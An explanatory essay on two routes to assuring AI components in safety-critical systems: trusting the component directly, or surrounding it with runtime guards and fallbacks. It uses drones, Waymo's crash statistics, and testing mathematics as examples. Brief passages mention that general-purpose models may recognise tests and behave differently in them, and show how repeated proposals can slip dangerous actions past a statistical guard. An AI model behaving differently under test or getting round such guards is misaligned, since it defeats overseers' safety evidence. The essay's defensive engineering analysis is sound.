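# Dependability versus trustworthiness: two routes to assuring AI components in safety-critical systems

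## The two routes and the terms they use

A safety-critical system, such as aircraft controls, railway signals or nuclear reactor shutdown equipment, is one whose failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage. Before such a system goes into service, its makers have to justify the claim that harmful failures will stay below a stated rate. Engineers call this assurance. For conventional software, assurance depends largely on understanding the program, which is possible because people wrote its rules and other people can read and check them. A learned component, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images, gets its behaviour from training on examples. Its makers can inspect every number inside it and still not know what it will do with an image it has never processed.

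Engineers who want to use such a component anyway have two broad options. They can trust it as little as possible and base the safety argument on simpler parts that check and override it. Or they can gather evidence about the component itself, from its data, training, testing and mathematical analysis, until it supports the safety claim. Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), called these the dependability and trustworthiness perspectives. Robin Bloomfield works at City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby at SRI International, a research institute in California. Both write from the dependability perspective.

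Two of their cases show how much the choice depends on the system. In one, a neural network flies a drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace so that it doesn't hit anyone outside. A position sensor and some arithmetic can detect when the drone is nearing the edge, without any machine learning.

The other case is a self-driving car on a public street, where the harm is a collision and the people and vehicles to avoid are moving. No sensor reports a cyclist eight metres ahead as directly as a thermometer reports a temperature, so the car has to build a local model, a constantly updated picture of the road layout and everyone else's position. It does this with networks that interpret data from cameras and lidar (laser range-finding). Bloomfield and Rushby point out in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) that conventional engineering can produce a part that checks driving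 decisions against the local model, but it still depends on the model being right.

### Faults, errors and failures

The standard vocabulary comes from a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. It defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of an error.

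Suppose the car's training images contained very few people pushing bicycles at night. The resulting weakness in the network is a fault, and it can lie dormant for years. If such a person steps into the road one evening and the local model doesn't show them, that omission is an error. The system fails if the car then drives into the person. Many errors don't lead to a failure, and this one won't if the next camera frame corrects the model in time.

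The same chain applies at every level, because each component is itself a small system. A network that misses a pedestrian has failed as a component, but the car may still stop. Ibrahim Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, writes of AI in general in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025) that safety belongs to the whole system in its setting, and that the redundancy, diversity and monitoring in the design help determine how far an AI failure spreads.

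A service can also fail while meeting its specification, if the specification describes the job badly. Careful people can reduce this problem in conventional software. It is a bigger problem for a pedestrian detector, because nobody has specified in checkable terms what counts as a pedestrian in an array of pixels.

Engineers have three strategies against failure. Fault avoidance means keeping faults out of a part, or finding and removing them before use. Fault tolerance means accepting that some faults will remain and stopping the errors they cause from becoming failures. Resilience is the ability to cope with events that the designers did not foresee. The trustworthiness route applies fault avoidance to the learned component. Better data, better training and closer analysis should leave fewer faults in it. The dependability route builds fault tolerance around the component. Resilience matters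 to both routes, because training sets and safety checks reflect what somebody thought of in advance.

Avižienis and colleagues had already described the choice without reference to machine learning. If system A depends on system B, and B is probably not dependable enough for A, they recommend improving B, reducing A's dependence on it, or adding fault tolerance.

### Two definitions and a sliding scale

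The dependability perspective requires those who build, assure and evaluate a critical system to have a near-complete understanding of how it works, what its hazards are, how the design removes or reduces them, and why everyone can be sure that the design was implemented correctly. In Bloomfield and Rushby's account, people cannot understand a learned component this well, because its inner workings are opaque and testing covers only a small fraction of the situations it may encounter. So something outside the component has to guard it by checking its behaviour during operation and overriding it when a safety condition is about to fail.

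The trustworthiness perspective holds that some assurance is possible for the behaviour of learned components if their makers suitably develop, analyse, test, augment or restrict them. It holds only that engineers can sometimes assure these components well enough directly, so a person can accept this claim for a small network with a narrow job and reject it for a large one that drives a car. This is one reason Bloomfield and Rushby treat the two perspectives as ends of a spectrum and see merit in both.

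A system's assurance case shows where it sits on the spectrum. This is a structured document that makes a claim about the system, such as "the drone will not leave its airspace", breaks it into smaller claims, and links each one to evidence by explicit argument. For autonomous vehicles, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) ask in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* that the case cover at least what the system is and where it will operate, how much trust it needs, whether it deserves enough trust for a first deployment, and whether it will still deserve it as the world changes.

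Assurance credit is the share of the safety claim that the case allows to rest on a given component or piece of evidence. Suppose, for example, that the drone is allowed to escape from its airspace at most once in a million flight hours. If the network steers for the boundary *r* times per hour, and the guard then fails to stop the drone with probability *p* (the guard's "probability of failure on demand"), the drone escapes *r* × *p* times per hour on average.

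| Credit given to the network | Assumed or supported *r* | Required *p* |
|---|---|---|
| None | Once an hour, as a pessimistic assumption | One in a million |
| Partial | Once in a thousand hours | One in a thousand |
| Full | Once in a million hours | No guard needed |

The multiplication is valid only if *p* describes the approaches that this network makes. A guard that handles slow drifts well may do badly against sudden dives, so if the network's faults produce mostly dives, the guard's average record is misleading.

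The drone can sit close to the "none" end of the scale because its guard needs so little information. A car in which one network turns camera images directly into steering and braking, with nothing to check it, would need full credit for that network. Most proposals for cars fall between these two. Bloomfield and Rushby argue from the dependability side, but even they are willing to give a learned part some credit when its job is simple. Their example is a selector that recognises the driving situation, such as highway or city traffic, and switches on the matching emergency system.

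### What the words do not mean

"Trustworthiness" is an unfortunate label for a route contrasted with dependability. Dependability originally meant that people have good grounds for trusting the service a system gives, and Avižienis and colleagues compared the two concepts and found them essentially equivalent in their goals. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the older usage in a footnote, but they chose the names for this contrast themselves. Elsewhere in the safety literature, neither word necessarily refers to one of the two routes.

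In policy writing, "trustworthy" has a much broader meaning. *Update Opacity* (2026) traces how European guidelines and related standards extend trustworthy AI beyond reliable performance to include transparency, privacy, accountability and human oversight. Guo, Foster and Buckley (2026), in *Assuring trustworthy AI*, describe it as a combination of legal, ethical and technical conditions. A hospital system could meet many of these conditions without any evidence of how often its network makes a dangerous mistake. The trustworthiness route concerns that kind of evidence.

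Neither route is about whether users trust the system. Trust is a person's decision to rely on something, and trustworthiness consists of the properties that would justify that decision. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) adds that people can trust systems that do not deserve it and distrust ones that do. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, which suits engineering better. By their definition, a designer who provides no way to tolerate a component's failures has trusted that component, perhaps without thinking about it.

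*Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (2025), by Winther and Fredriksen of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, draws a more closely related distinction. "Safe AI" is the demand that the AI itself be safe, while "safe use of AI" is the demand that the system using it be safe. Their example is a modern car. They argue that adaptive cruise control and blind-spot warnings can use AI freely because a separate collision-avoidance function handles safety, and that function can run on radar or lidar with simple rules. If the AI behaves oddly, it triggers the safety function more often than it should. This is a reliability problem, which usually requires much less rigorous assurance than a safety problem.

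Winther and Fredriksen acknowledge that their example is simplified. Their lane-keeping solution relies on a cable in the road base, which few existing streets have. Triggering a safety function can also cause harm. Bloomfield and Rushby note that automatic emergency braking can cause a rear-end collision. Still, the evidence an assurance case needs depends on what job the AI has in the system. The case needs evidence about the AI if the AI is a key safety element, and about the other parts and the architecture if those parts manage safety.

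Winther and Fredriksen define "safe use of AI" to include "safe AI", so the two phrases do not correspond exactly to the dependability and trustworthiness routes. For example, a car that relied wholly on a thoroughly assured network would count as a safe use of AI, but it would also be a pure case of the trustworthiness route. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) comes close to equating the phrases with the two routes when it borrows them to describe the basic tension in the field.

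### An older problem of the same shape

Engineers faced a version of this choice before neural networks. Critical systems often contain purchased software, such as an operating system or a compiler, whose development history the buyer cannot see. This is usually called SOUP, for software of uncertain (or unknown) pedigree. In the medical-device standard IEC 62304, the P stands for "provenance", according to LIMSWiki's *Software of unknown pedigree*.

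In 2001 the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, published a study of how to justify such software. *Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP)*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome, summarises its advice. Designers should work out how each bought-in part could fail dangerously and then limit the effects, for instance by isolating the part, wrapping it in an interface that restricts what it can do, or adding outside safety checks. Alternatively, they can produce evidence that the part fails so rarely that it needs no defences during operation. The first approach is the dependability route and the second is the trustworthiness route, though they didn't get those names until more than twenty years later.

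The worked example mixes the two. DUST-EXPERT is a program that advises factories on handling explosive dusts, and its target allowed a dangerous answer in between one in a hundred and one in a thousand consultations. The safety case gave Microsoft Windows hardly any credit, and little was needed because the user would see a crash or a freeze if Windows failed. But a fault in the system that turned the program's Prolog rules into running code could produce a wrong answer that looked right. The defences against this were separate checks of the code, acceptance tests, and statistical tests meant to show that the program met the one-in-a-thousand target.

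Bishop and colleagues also give a formula for how much credit a record of use can earn. After a total usage time *t*, the mean time to failure is at least

*e* · *t* / (*N* · *d*)

where *N* is the number of faults in the software at release, *d* is the number of times a fault causes a failure before the makers fix it, and *e* is about 2.718. The reasoning is that users soon run into a fault that shows itself often, while a fault that almost never shows itself does little harm, so there is a worst case in between. Software with ten initial faults, each fixed at its first failure, would after a thousand years of combined use have a mean time to failure of at least 272 years. New functions bring new faults with hardly any usage behind them, and those then dominate the failure rate.

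This part of the precedent does not apply well to learned components. Nobody can count the faults in a large neural network, and its makers usually cannot fix one without changing anything else. Retraining changes behaviour in many places at once, so a retrained network looks more like a new release than a bug fix. The advice about isolation, wrappers and outside checks carries over more easily because it does not require knowing what is inside the component.

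### Who leans which way

Engineers from aviation, rail and nuclear power tend to favour external checks. They have used them for decades, in reactor trip systems and in railway signals that go to "stop" when something breaks, and their systems contain plenty of conventional parts from which to build them. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that developers whose systems are mostly AI speak instead of making the AI "trustworthy" or "aligning" it. They attribute this partly to unfamiliarity with the older principles, an explanation that reflects a dependability engineer's perspective. They also note that when a system is little more than a wrapper around a large language model, there is little outside the model to hold a safeguard, so people expect the safeguards to go inside it.

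## Why testing alone cannot show that failures are rare enough

After a major system failure, the press and the public usually say that the makers didn't test the system enough. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that for the most critical systems no feasible amount of testing is enough. Their argument for the dependability route has four premises:

1. The tolerable rate of dangerous failures is very low.
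2. A test without failures supports a claim only about as long as the test itself.
3. An understanding of how the system works has to fill the gap between the test and the claim.
4. Nobody has that kind of understanding of learned components.

If all four are true, evidence about a learned component cannot justify relying on it where a failure would be catastrophic. The safety argument then has to rest on other parts of the system.

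### How rare is rare enough

The best-known target comes from civil aviation. Under American certification guidance, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the total life of all aircraft of a given type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 100 million to a billion flights. An average flight lasts about 90 minutes, so the upper figure equals 1.5 billion hours, and the tolerable rate is roughly one failure in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

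A required failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is less extreme than it looks. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) applies it to a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying nine hours a day for 30 years. Over the fleet's roughly 100 million flight hours, a single critical system would have a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophic failure, and each aircraft has many such systems.

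For cars, Bloomfield and Rushby start from the American rate of a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. A tenfold improvement would mean about one per billion miles. At an average of 30 mph, a billion miles takes 33 million hours, so the target is 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. They doubt that the public would accept even this. Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, said it would be a disaster if driverless cars killed 320 people a year in Germany, where about 3,200 now die in traffic. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that driverless cars may have to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, which means a target of 3 × 10⁻⁹ or 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. This is a guess about public opinion, and the case against relying on testing alone is much weaker if people would accept cars that are only somewhat safer than human drivers.

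Many other uses can tolerate far more frequent failures. The dust-explosion adviser described earlier had a target of between one dangerous answer in 100 and one in 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. Designers can also relax the target for a component by adding other protection. Under British nuclear guidance of the early 1990s, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed a lower failure rate had to achieve it through separate safety mechanisms. The premise that safety-critical systems need very low failure rates is therefore true of flight controls and probably of driverless cars, but false of many others.

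### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose that a system fails at a constant but unknown rate *λ* per hour. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is *e*^(−*λn*). Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who knows nothing about *λ* and in effect treats every value as equally likely. After *n* clean hours the high values have become implausible, because a system that bad would probably have failed by now. Averaging over the values that remain, the chance of another *t* hours without failure is

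*n* / (*n* + *t*)

When *t* equals *n*, this is one half, so *n* clean hours give only even odds that the next *n* will be clean. The chance that the next 10*n* will be clean is one in eleven. An observer who wants even odds of a billion clean hours must first watch a billion clean hours, which takes a little under 115,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would still need more than a century.

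The usual standard is 95% confidence, which requires a longer test. If the true failure rate is *λ* per hour, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* hours is *e*^(−*λn*), which falls to about 5% when *λn* is 3. A failure-free test therefore has to last about 3 divided by the target rate, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Target | Clean testing needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| One failure in a thousand demands | 3,000 demands |
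| One failure in a million demands | 3 million demands |
| One death in 100 million miles (roughly the US average) | 300 million miles |
| One death in a billion miles | 3 billion miles |
| One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

The 50% figure depends on how the observer represents ignorance, and another standard choice raises it to 71%. But no such adjustment closes a gap of several orders of magnitude, as Littlewood and Strigini say.

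Repairing each fault as it appears doesn't make testing sufficient either. In Littlewood and Strigini's test data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. As with purchased software, the faults that cause frequent failures are found first, and the rest take longer and longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

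The top rows of the table are easy to meet for some components. Three thousand trials is an ordinary test programme, and a computer can run three million if it can also judge the results. However, the trials have to be a random sample of real use, the test equipment has to reproduce real conditions, and the pass/fail judgements have to be correct. The system must also behave in the test as it will in service. This assumption fails for general-purpose models that recognise tests. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the general safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

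Testers can learn faster than the rule of three allows by counting less serious events, which happen more often, or by simulating difficult situations. These methods need less running time but rely on assumptions about how the lesser events relate to the serious ones, or how the simulation relates to the road. Driverless cars have now produced enough data to assess how much testers can learn this way.

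### What driverless fleets have shown so far

In *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (2019), Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues thought that trials and road experience were unlikely to establish safety by themselves. Fleets were small then. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Six months earlier the total was about 170 million, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. At that pace, the fleet probably passed 300 million miles before the end of the summer.

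Two people died in crashes involving Waymos during those miles, though. In January 2025, a Tesla travelling at 98 mph hit a line of cars waiting at a red light in San Francisco and killed a person in one of them. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) recounts that this car then bumped an empty Waymo. Understanding AI describes the second death, in September 2025. A motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the Waymo entered a parking lot, and the impact threw the rider in front of another car. The rider died in hospital. A third death came after the period those miles cover. *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (CBS News, 2026) reports that a car in Dallas struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane.

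Nothing in these accounts suggests that the Waymo caused the death. But the human average includes crashes in which the driver was not at fault, so a like-for-like comparison has to count such crashes for Waymo too. With two deaths counted, the multiplier of 3 in the rule rises to about 6.3, and the fleet needs about 630 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the US average. If both crashes are left out, 271.3 million miles gives 93% confidence, but crashes of the same kind must then be left out of the human average, which lowers it and makes it harder to beat.

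Waymo makes a fair point that most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so a fleet's record should be compared with the number of human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes per mile. This rate is higher than the rate of fatal crashes, so using it would shorten the test distance required. But Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had on the same streets. This implies three such crashes, compared with about 58 predicted by the human benchmark, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Independent analyses also favour Waymo. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports up to the end of 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have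 reported to the police. Counting only those, Waymo's crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers. Understanding AI examined 78 serious Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 and found that another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them.

Inferring few deaths from few serious injuries assumes that serious crashes turn fatal about as often for Waymo as for human drivers. That seems reasonable for familiar kinds of crash, and Waymo supports it with a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In the simulation, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The assumption is weaker for failures that human drivers don't have. The numbers are also small enough for a single crash to affect the result. A report from Hunter College and the group Open Plans concluded that Waymo's rate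 of fatal and serious crashes is 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. Miller rejects this conclusion and notes that the San Francisco crash accounted for a third of the statistical case for it.

Software updates are a bigger difficulty than the shortage of miles. Waymo pools the record of all its software and hardware releases, since splitting it up would reduce its statistical power, and assesses each new release separately before deployment. A release that stays on the road for two months at the pace of early 2026 covers about 33 million miles. If nobody dies in those miles, the record rules out only a death rate worse than one in 11 million miles, which is nine times the human average. Littlewood and Strigini's warning about repairs also applies to updates, because a bad one can make a system worse by any amount and only a long run without failures afterwards restores confidence.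 Pooling is sensible if each release is at least as safe as the one before, but other evidence has to show that it is.

The surroundings also change. On Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS, an insurers' research institute, compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. The institute's summary of their study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, puts Waymo's rate 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. None of the cities in Waymo's data gets much snow. In June 2026 the company recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction zones (Miller 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

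Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out some failures. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV trying to get round it collided with a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven only a limited distance so far. It also excludes crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo, because police data on human crashes omit vehicles that escaped contact. Together, these exclusions hide a kind of harm that stopped robotaxis can cause. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, finds that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives carry no passenger. This also complicates the comparison, because there are fewer people on board to injure. Waymo responds that crashes in which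 an airbag deploys are also down by 82%, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

Road experience has shown more than critics expected in 2019. In its present cities, Waymo's fleet has seriously hurt far fewer people than human drivers would have. But to show that it meets a target of one death per billion miles, the fleet would need at least ten times its present mileage. At 30 mph, its 271 million miles so far amount to about nine million hours, less than a hundredth of the running time needed for the aviation target.

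### How prior confidence changes the arithmetic

All of this assumes an observer who knows only the system's record, but engineers who have examined the design know more. Suppose they are 95% confident that it contains no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby combine this confidence with test results through conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the worst case for the other 5%.

The engineers estimate that 950 of every 1,000 systems of this kind have no faults and so will never fail because of one. The other 50 fail at some unknown rate. If the rate is high, most of them fail the *n*-hour test. If it is very low, they pass but rarely fail afterwards. The worst case is in between, at about one failure every 4*n* hours, when 39 of the 50 pass the test and only 3 of those also get through the next 10*n* hours. In that case, 989 of the 1,000 systems pass the test, and 953 of those (96%) run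 for the next 10*n* hours without failing.

In general form, let *x* be the chance that a faulty system passes the test. The chance that a system which has passed will survive another 10*n* hours is

(0.95 + 0.05*x*¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05*x*)

and this is never below 0.964, whatever the value of *x*. The ignorant observer, with the same test result, had one chance in eleven.

The test itself contributes little to this improvement. Before it began, the engineers could already claim at least a 95% chance of operation without failure for any length of time. If they had started with only 10% confidence that there were no faults, the same clean test would guarantee only about a 16% chance of operation without failure. Littlewood and Strigini similarly concluded in 1993 that an observer who wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours after a thousand hours of testing has to more or less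 believe it from the start.

This is a serious problem for learned components. Nobody would say that a pedestrian detector is 95% likely to contain no faults, because its makers already know that it misses some pedestrians. The method could still help with a narrower claim, such as that no fault in the detector can cause the whole car to fail dangerously, but confidence in that claim has to come from the rest of the car.

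Bootstrapping builds assurance in stages. An aircraft type needs assurance for about a billion hours in total, but it may fly only 100,000 hours in its first year, when few aircraft are in service. Given the prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing is enough to provide assurance for that year, and ten copies running in parallel can complete it in six weeks. A first year without failures then supports a longer second period, and so on.

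In Bloomfield and Rushby's account, the safety researcher Philip Koopman rejects bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it when it starts from justified prior confidence. He also objects that early users bear more risk. In the worked example, the guaranteed 96% leaves up to a 3.6% chance of failure in the first 100,000 hours, an average of 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 360 times the aviation target.

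Bloomfield and Rushby agree that the early risk is higher but defend it as ethically sound, because the risk is tolerable at every stage and operating experience reduces it further. This defence depends on someone having decided how much risk is tolerable in the first year, and it is easier to accept for people who chose to be early users than for pedestrians near a new robotaxi, who didn't choose the risk. Waymo offers a different justification, citing a RAND Corporation study in which deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This justification concerns total harm and doesn't address the complaint about who bears the early risk.

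A failure doesn't have to end the process. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults improves long-run safety, even if the fleet keeps operating and some repairs are imperfect. The model suits aviation well because aviation rules forbid designs in which a single fault can cause a catastrophe, so most faults appear as incidents that investigators can learn from.

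### Where the confidence comes from

For aircraft software, the prior confidence comes from engineers who know what each part should do and have checked that the part does it. They use fairly ordinary methods, mainly code reviews, automated analysis and testing, all of which are slow and expensive. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure in this checking. The accidents came from problems in the requirements. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor.

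This record is good evidence that understanding can fill the gap between feasible testing and a very low failure rate, but it is harder to say how much confidence it justifies. Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical because, if a development method has succeeded on all *n* past projects and nothing else is known, the chance of success on the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Reaching 95% takes 18 successes in a row, and the projects have to be truly alike. The aviation guidance of the time acknowledged that nobody could estimate the probability of remaining software errors reliably enough to set numerical requirements. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, accept that such claims can rarely be certain and expect them to keep relying partly on expert judgement. Three more decades of experience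 since 1993 make 95% easier to defend for aviation software, but that figure is still a judgement.

Engineers also do not have to understand the whole system. Bloomfield and Rushby say that where analysis is difficult, assurance has to rely more on the architecture. If a simple guard can prevent the dangerous outcome, the engineers need to understand the guard and the conditions in which it acts. This weaker premise about understanding is more convincing, and it is all that the dependability route requires.

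The remaining claim is that nobody understands learned components well enough. Bloomfield and Rushby put this cautiously, saying that knowing how an implementation works in every circumstance is "seldom feasible for learned behaviours". Small networks with a few numerical inputs may be exceptions, since mathematical analysis can sometimes cover every input. The difference from conventional software is also one of degree. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet.

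Interpretability research, which studies how the computations inside a trained network produce its behaviour, is the most direct challenge to this claim. By 2025 researchers could trace some individual outputs of large language models through identifiable steps inside the model, so these networks are not completely opaque. But an assurance case has to cover all of a network's behaviour. The 95% confidence in the worked example was confidence that there are no faults anywhere. Explaining why a network braked for one pedestrian doesn't establish that it will brake for the next. Even if researchers could explain 90% of a network's behaviour and found nothing dangerous there, the other 10% could still contain a dangerous fault. The lower the tolerable failure rate, the smaller the unexplained part that could still contain an unacceptable fault.

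Partly understanding how an AI component works can still improve the evidence from testing. If researchers discover that a detector recognises pedestrians partly by the crossing they stand on, testers can check whether it detects people elsewhere on the road. If researchers could also show that a new software release uses the same internal mechanisms to drive as the old one, the miles driven by the old release would count as evidence for the new one.

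## Guards that carry the safety argument in place of the learned component

Runtime assurance puts a small program, the guard, between the unassured learned component and the motors. The guard monitors the learned component and switches control to an assured fallback before the system reaches a state from which the fallback can no longer keep it safe. The safety argument then rests on the guard, the fallback and the switch between them.

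The best-known form of this design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed in the late 1990s so that engineers could upgrade control software while a system was running. Like a learned component, new software may perform better than the old software, but engineers have little evidence about it yet.

### The switching rule

A Simplex system has two controllers and a monitor. The first controller performs better but has no assurance. The second is a fallback that only has to keep the system safe and is simple enough to analyse completely. On a drone, it might brake and then hover. The monitor selects which controller's commands reach the motors.

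The monitor needs more than a list of forbidden states, because it must act while the fallback can still prevent a violation. A drone one metre inside its boundary and flying outward at 20 m/s has not broken any rule yet, but nothing can stop it in time. Engineers therefore define a smaller set within the permitted states, here called the recoverable set, from which the fallback can keep the system within its limits indefinitely. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) states two conditions for this set. The system must start inside it, and from every state in it, the fallback must have a safe action that leads to another state in the set.

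At each step, the monitor predicts where the controller's command would take the system by the next check. The command goes through only if the predicted state is recoverable. Otherwise, the fallback takes over immediately, while the system is still in a recoverable state. The system therefore never leaves the set of recoverable states, however bad the controller's commands are.

Calculating the recoverable set in advance is very hard for a machine with many moving parts. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoid this by having the guard repeatedly simulate the fallback from the current state during flight. If the simulated path stays within all limits and ends in a condition the fallback can hold, such as a hover inside the boundary, the current state is recoverable.

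For the drone that must stay inside a block of airspace, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Suppose that it flies towards the boundary at 20 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s². The guard takes 0.1 seconds to react, during which the speed stays constant, and the position sensor can be wrong by 3 metres. The guard must act when the measured distance to the boundary is

20² / (2 × 4) + 20 × 0.1 + 3 = 50 + 2 + 3 = 55 metres

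Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so at 40 m/s the answer is 207 metres.

This calculation depends on the braking figure but not on the network that flies the drone. If a tailwind cuts the braking to 3 m/s², the drone needs about 67 metres to stop. With the worst position error, it has only 50 metres left when braking begins, so it crosses the boundary at 10 m/s. The engineers have to choose a braking figure that holds in the worst wind, with the heaviest load and the weakest battery they allow.

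A hard switch between controllers can be abrupt. A safety filter instead changes the first controller's command only as much as safety requires. Many filters use a control barrier function, a number that measures how far the system is from the edge of the recoverable set, and they restrict how fast this number may fall. Singletary and colleagues use a simpler blend:

command = (1 − *λ*) × controller's command + *λ* × fallback's command

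The weight *λ* is close to 0 deep inside the safe set and rises to 1 at its edge. This method stopped a quadrotor drone flying at over 100 km/h before it reached a geofence. A shield applies the same idea to systems with separate, countable states, such as a robot on a grid, by blocking any action that leads out of the safe set.

### How much credit a guard can earn

The accident rate is the rate of dangerous commands multiplied by the guard's probability of failure on demand. If a network in an aircraft gives one dangerous command per 1,000 hours, the guard can fail at most once in a million demands to meet the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, since 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹.

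By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the guard fails less than once per million demands takes three million demands without a failure. At one demand per 1,000 hours, that would take three billion flight hours, as long as testing the whole aircraft against the target. A guard therefore saves testing time only if its makers create demands artificially instead of waiting for them in service. The drone's guard responds to little more than position and velocity, and a computer can simulate millions of approaches to the boundary. A small program with few inputs is also a good candidate for mathematical proof.

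The simulated approaches have to resemble those the network actually makes, which can change with retraining. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) describes this problem for vision-language models that judge whether a robot has completed its task. As the robot learns, it stops making the obvious mistakes, and the remaining ones are harder for the same model to detect.

Retraining a network to give fewer dangerous commands may not reduce the accident rate. Suppose that a network gives 100 dangerous commands a year. Its guard stops all 90 of the easy ones but misses one of the 10 hard ones, so it fails on 1% of demands. If retraining removes the 90 easy ones, multiplying the new demand rate by the old 1% predicts a tenfold improvement. But the guard still misses one of the remaining 10 commands each year, so its failure probability has risen to 10% even though the guard itself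 has not changed.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues note in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand* that engineers cannot multiply the failure rates of two channels to find how often both fail together, since the failures may not be independent. But if one channel, the guard, is simple enough that it may contain no faults, engineers can get a safe upper limit by multiplying the other channel's failure rate by the probability that the guard is not perfect. This works because whether the guard contains a fault does not depend on how hard the situation is. The limit is cautious, since it treats any imperfect guard as one that fails every time.

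If engineers are 95% confident that the guard is perfect, the limit for this aircraft is 5 × 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour. Reaching 10⁻⁹ by this method alone would require 99.9999% confidence, far more than anyone could defend on judgement. So for the most critical systems, the argument also needs evidence that a fault remaining in the guard would rarely matter. For a drone with a target of one escape in a million hours, the requirements are a thousand times less strict.

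### Replacing the component without repeating the argument

A retrained network has almost no track record. If the safety argument held for any component behind the guard, the makers could retrain the network as often as they liked. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) worked out when such an argument is possible and showed that one common way of building guards fails.

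Many learned controllers propose another action if the guard rejects the first. Suppose the guard runs a statistical test on each proposal and accepts 5% of dangerous ones. If the controller makes ten dangerous proposals in a row and the guard's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 50 dangerous proposals, the chance is about 92%. Retrying after each rejection is enough to cause this, even if the controller isn't adversarial.

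The growth depends on how often the guard's errors coincide. The figure stays at 5% if the guard is wrong about either all ten proposals or none of them, and rises to 50% if it is never wrong about more than one.

Wan and colleagues solve this by having the guard certify a whole set of actions before it checks any proposal. The drone's guard, for example, could use its sensor readings to calculate every acceleration that keeps the drone recoverable, wherever the drone might be within the sensor's margin of error. The guard then accepts a proposal only if it belongs to this set. A dangerous action can get through only if the set contains one, so if the chance of that is 5%, it remains 5% even after a thousand proposals.

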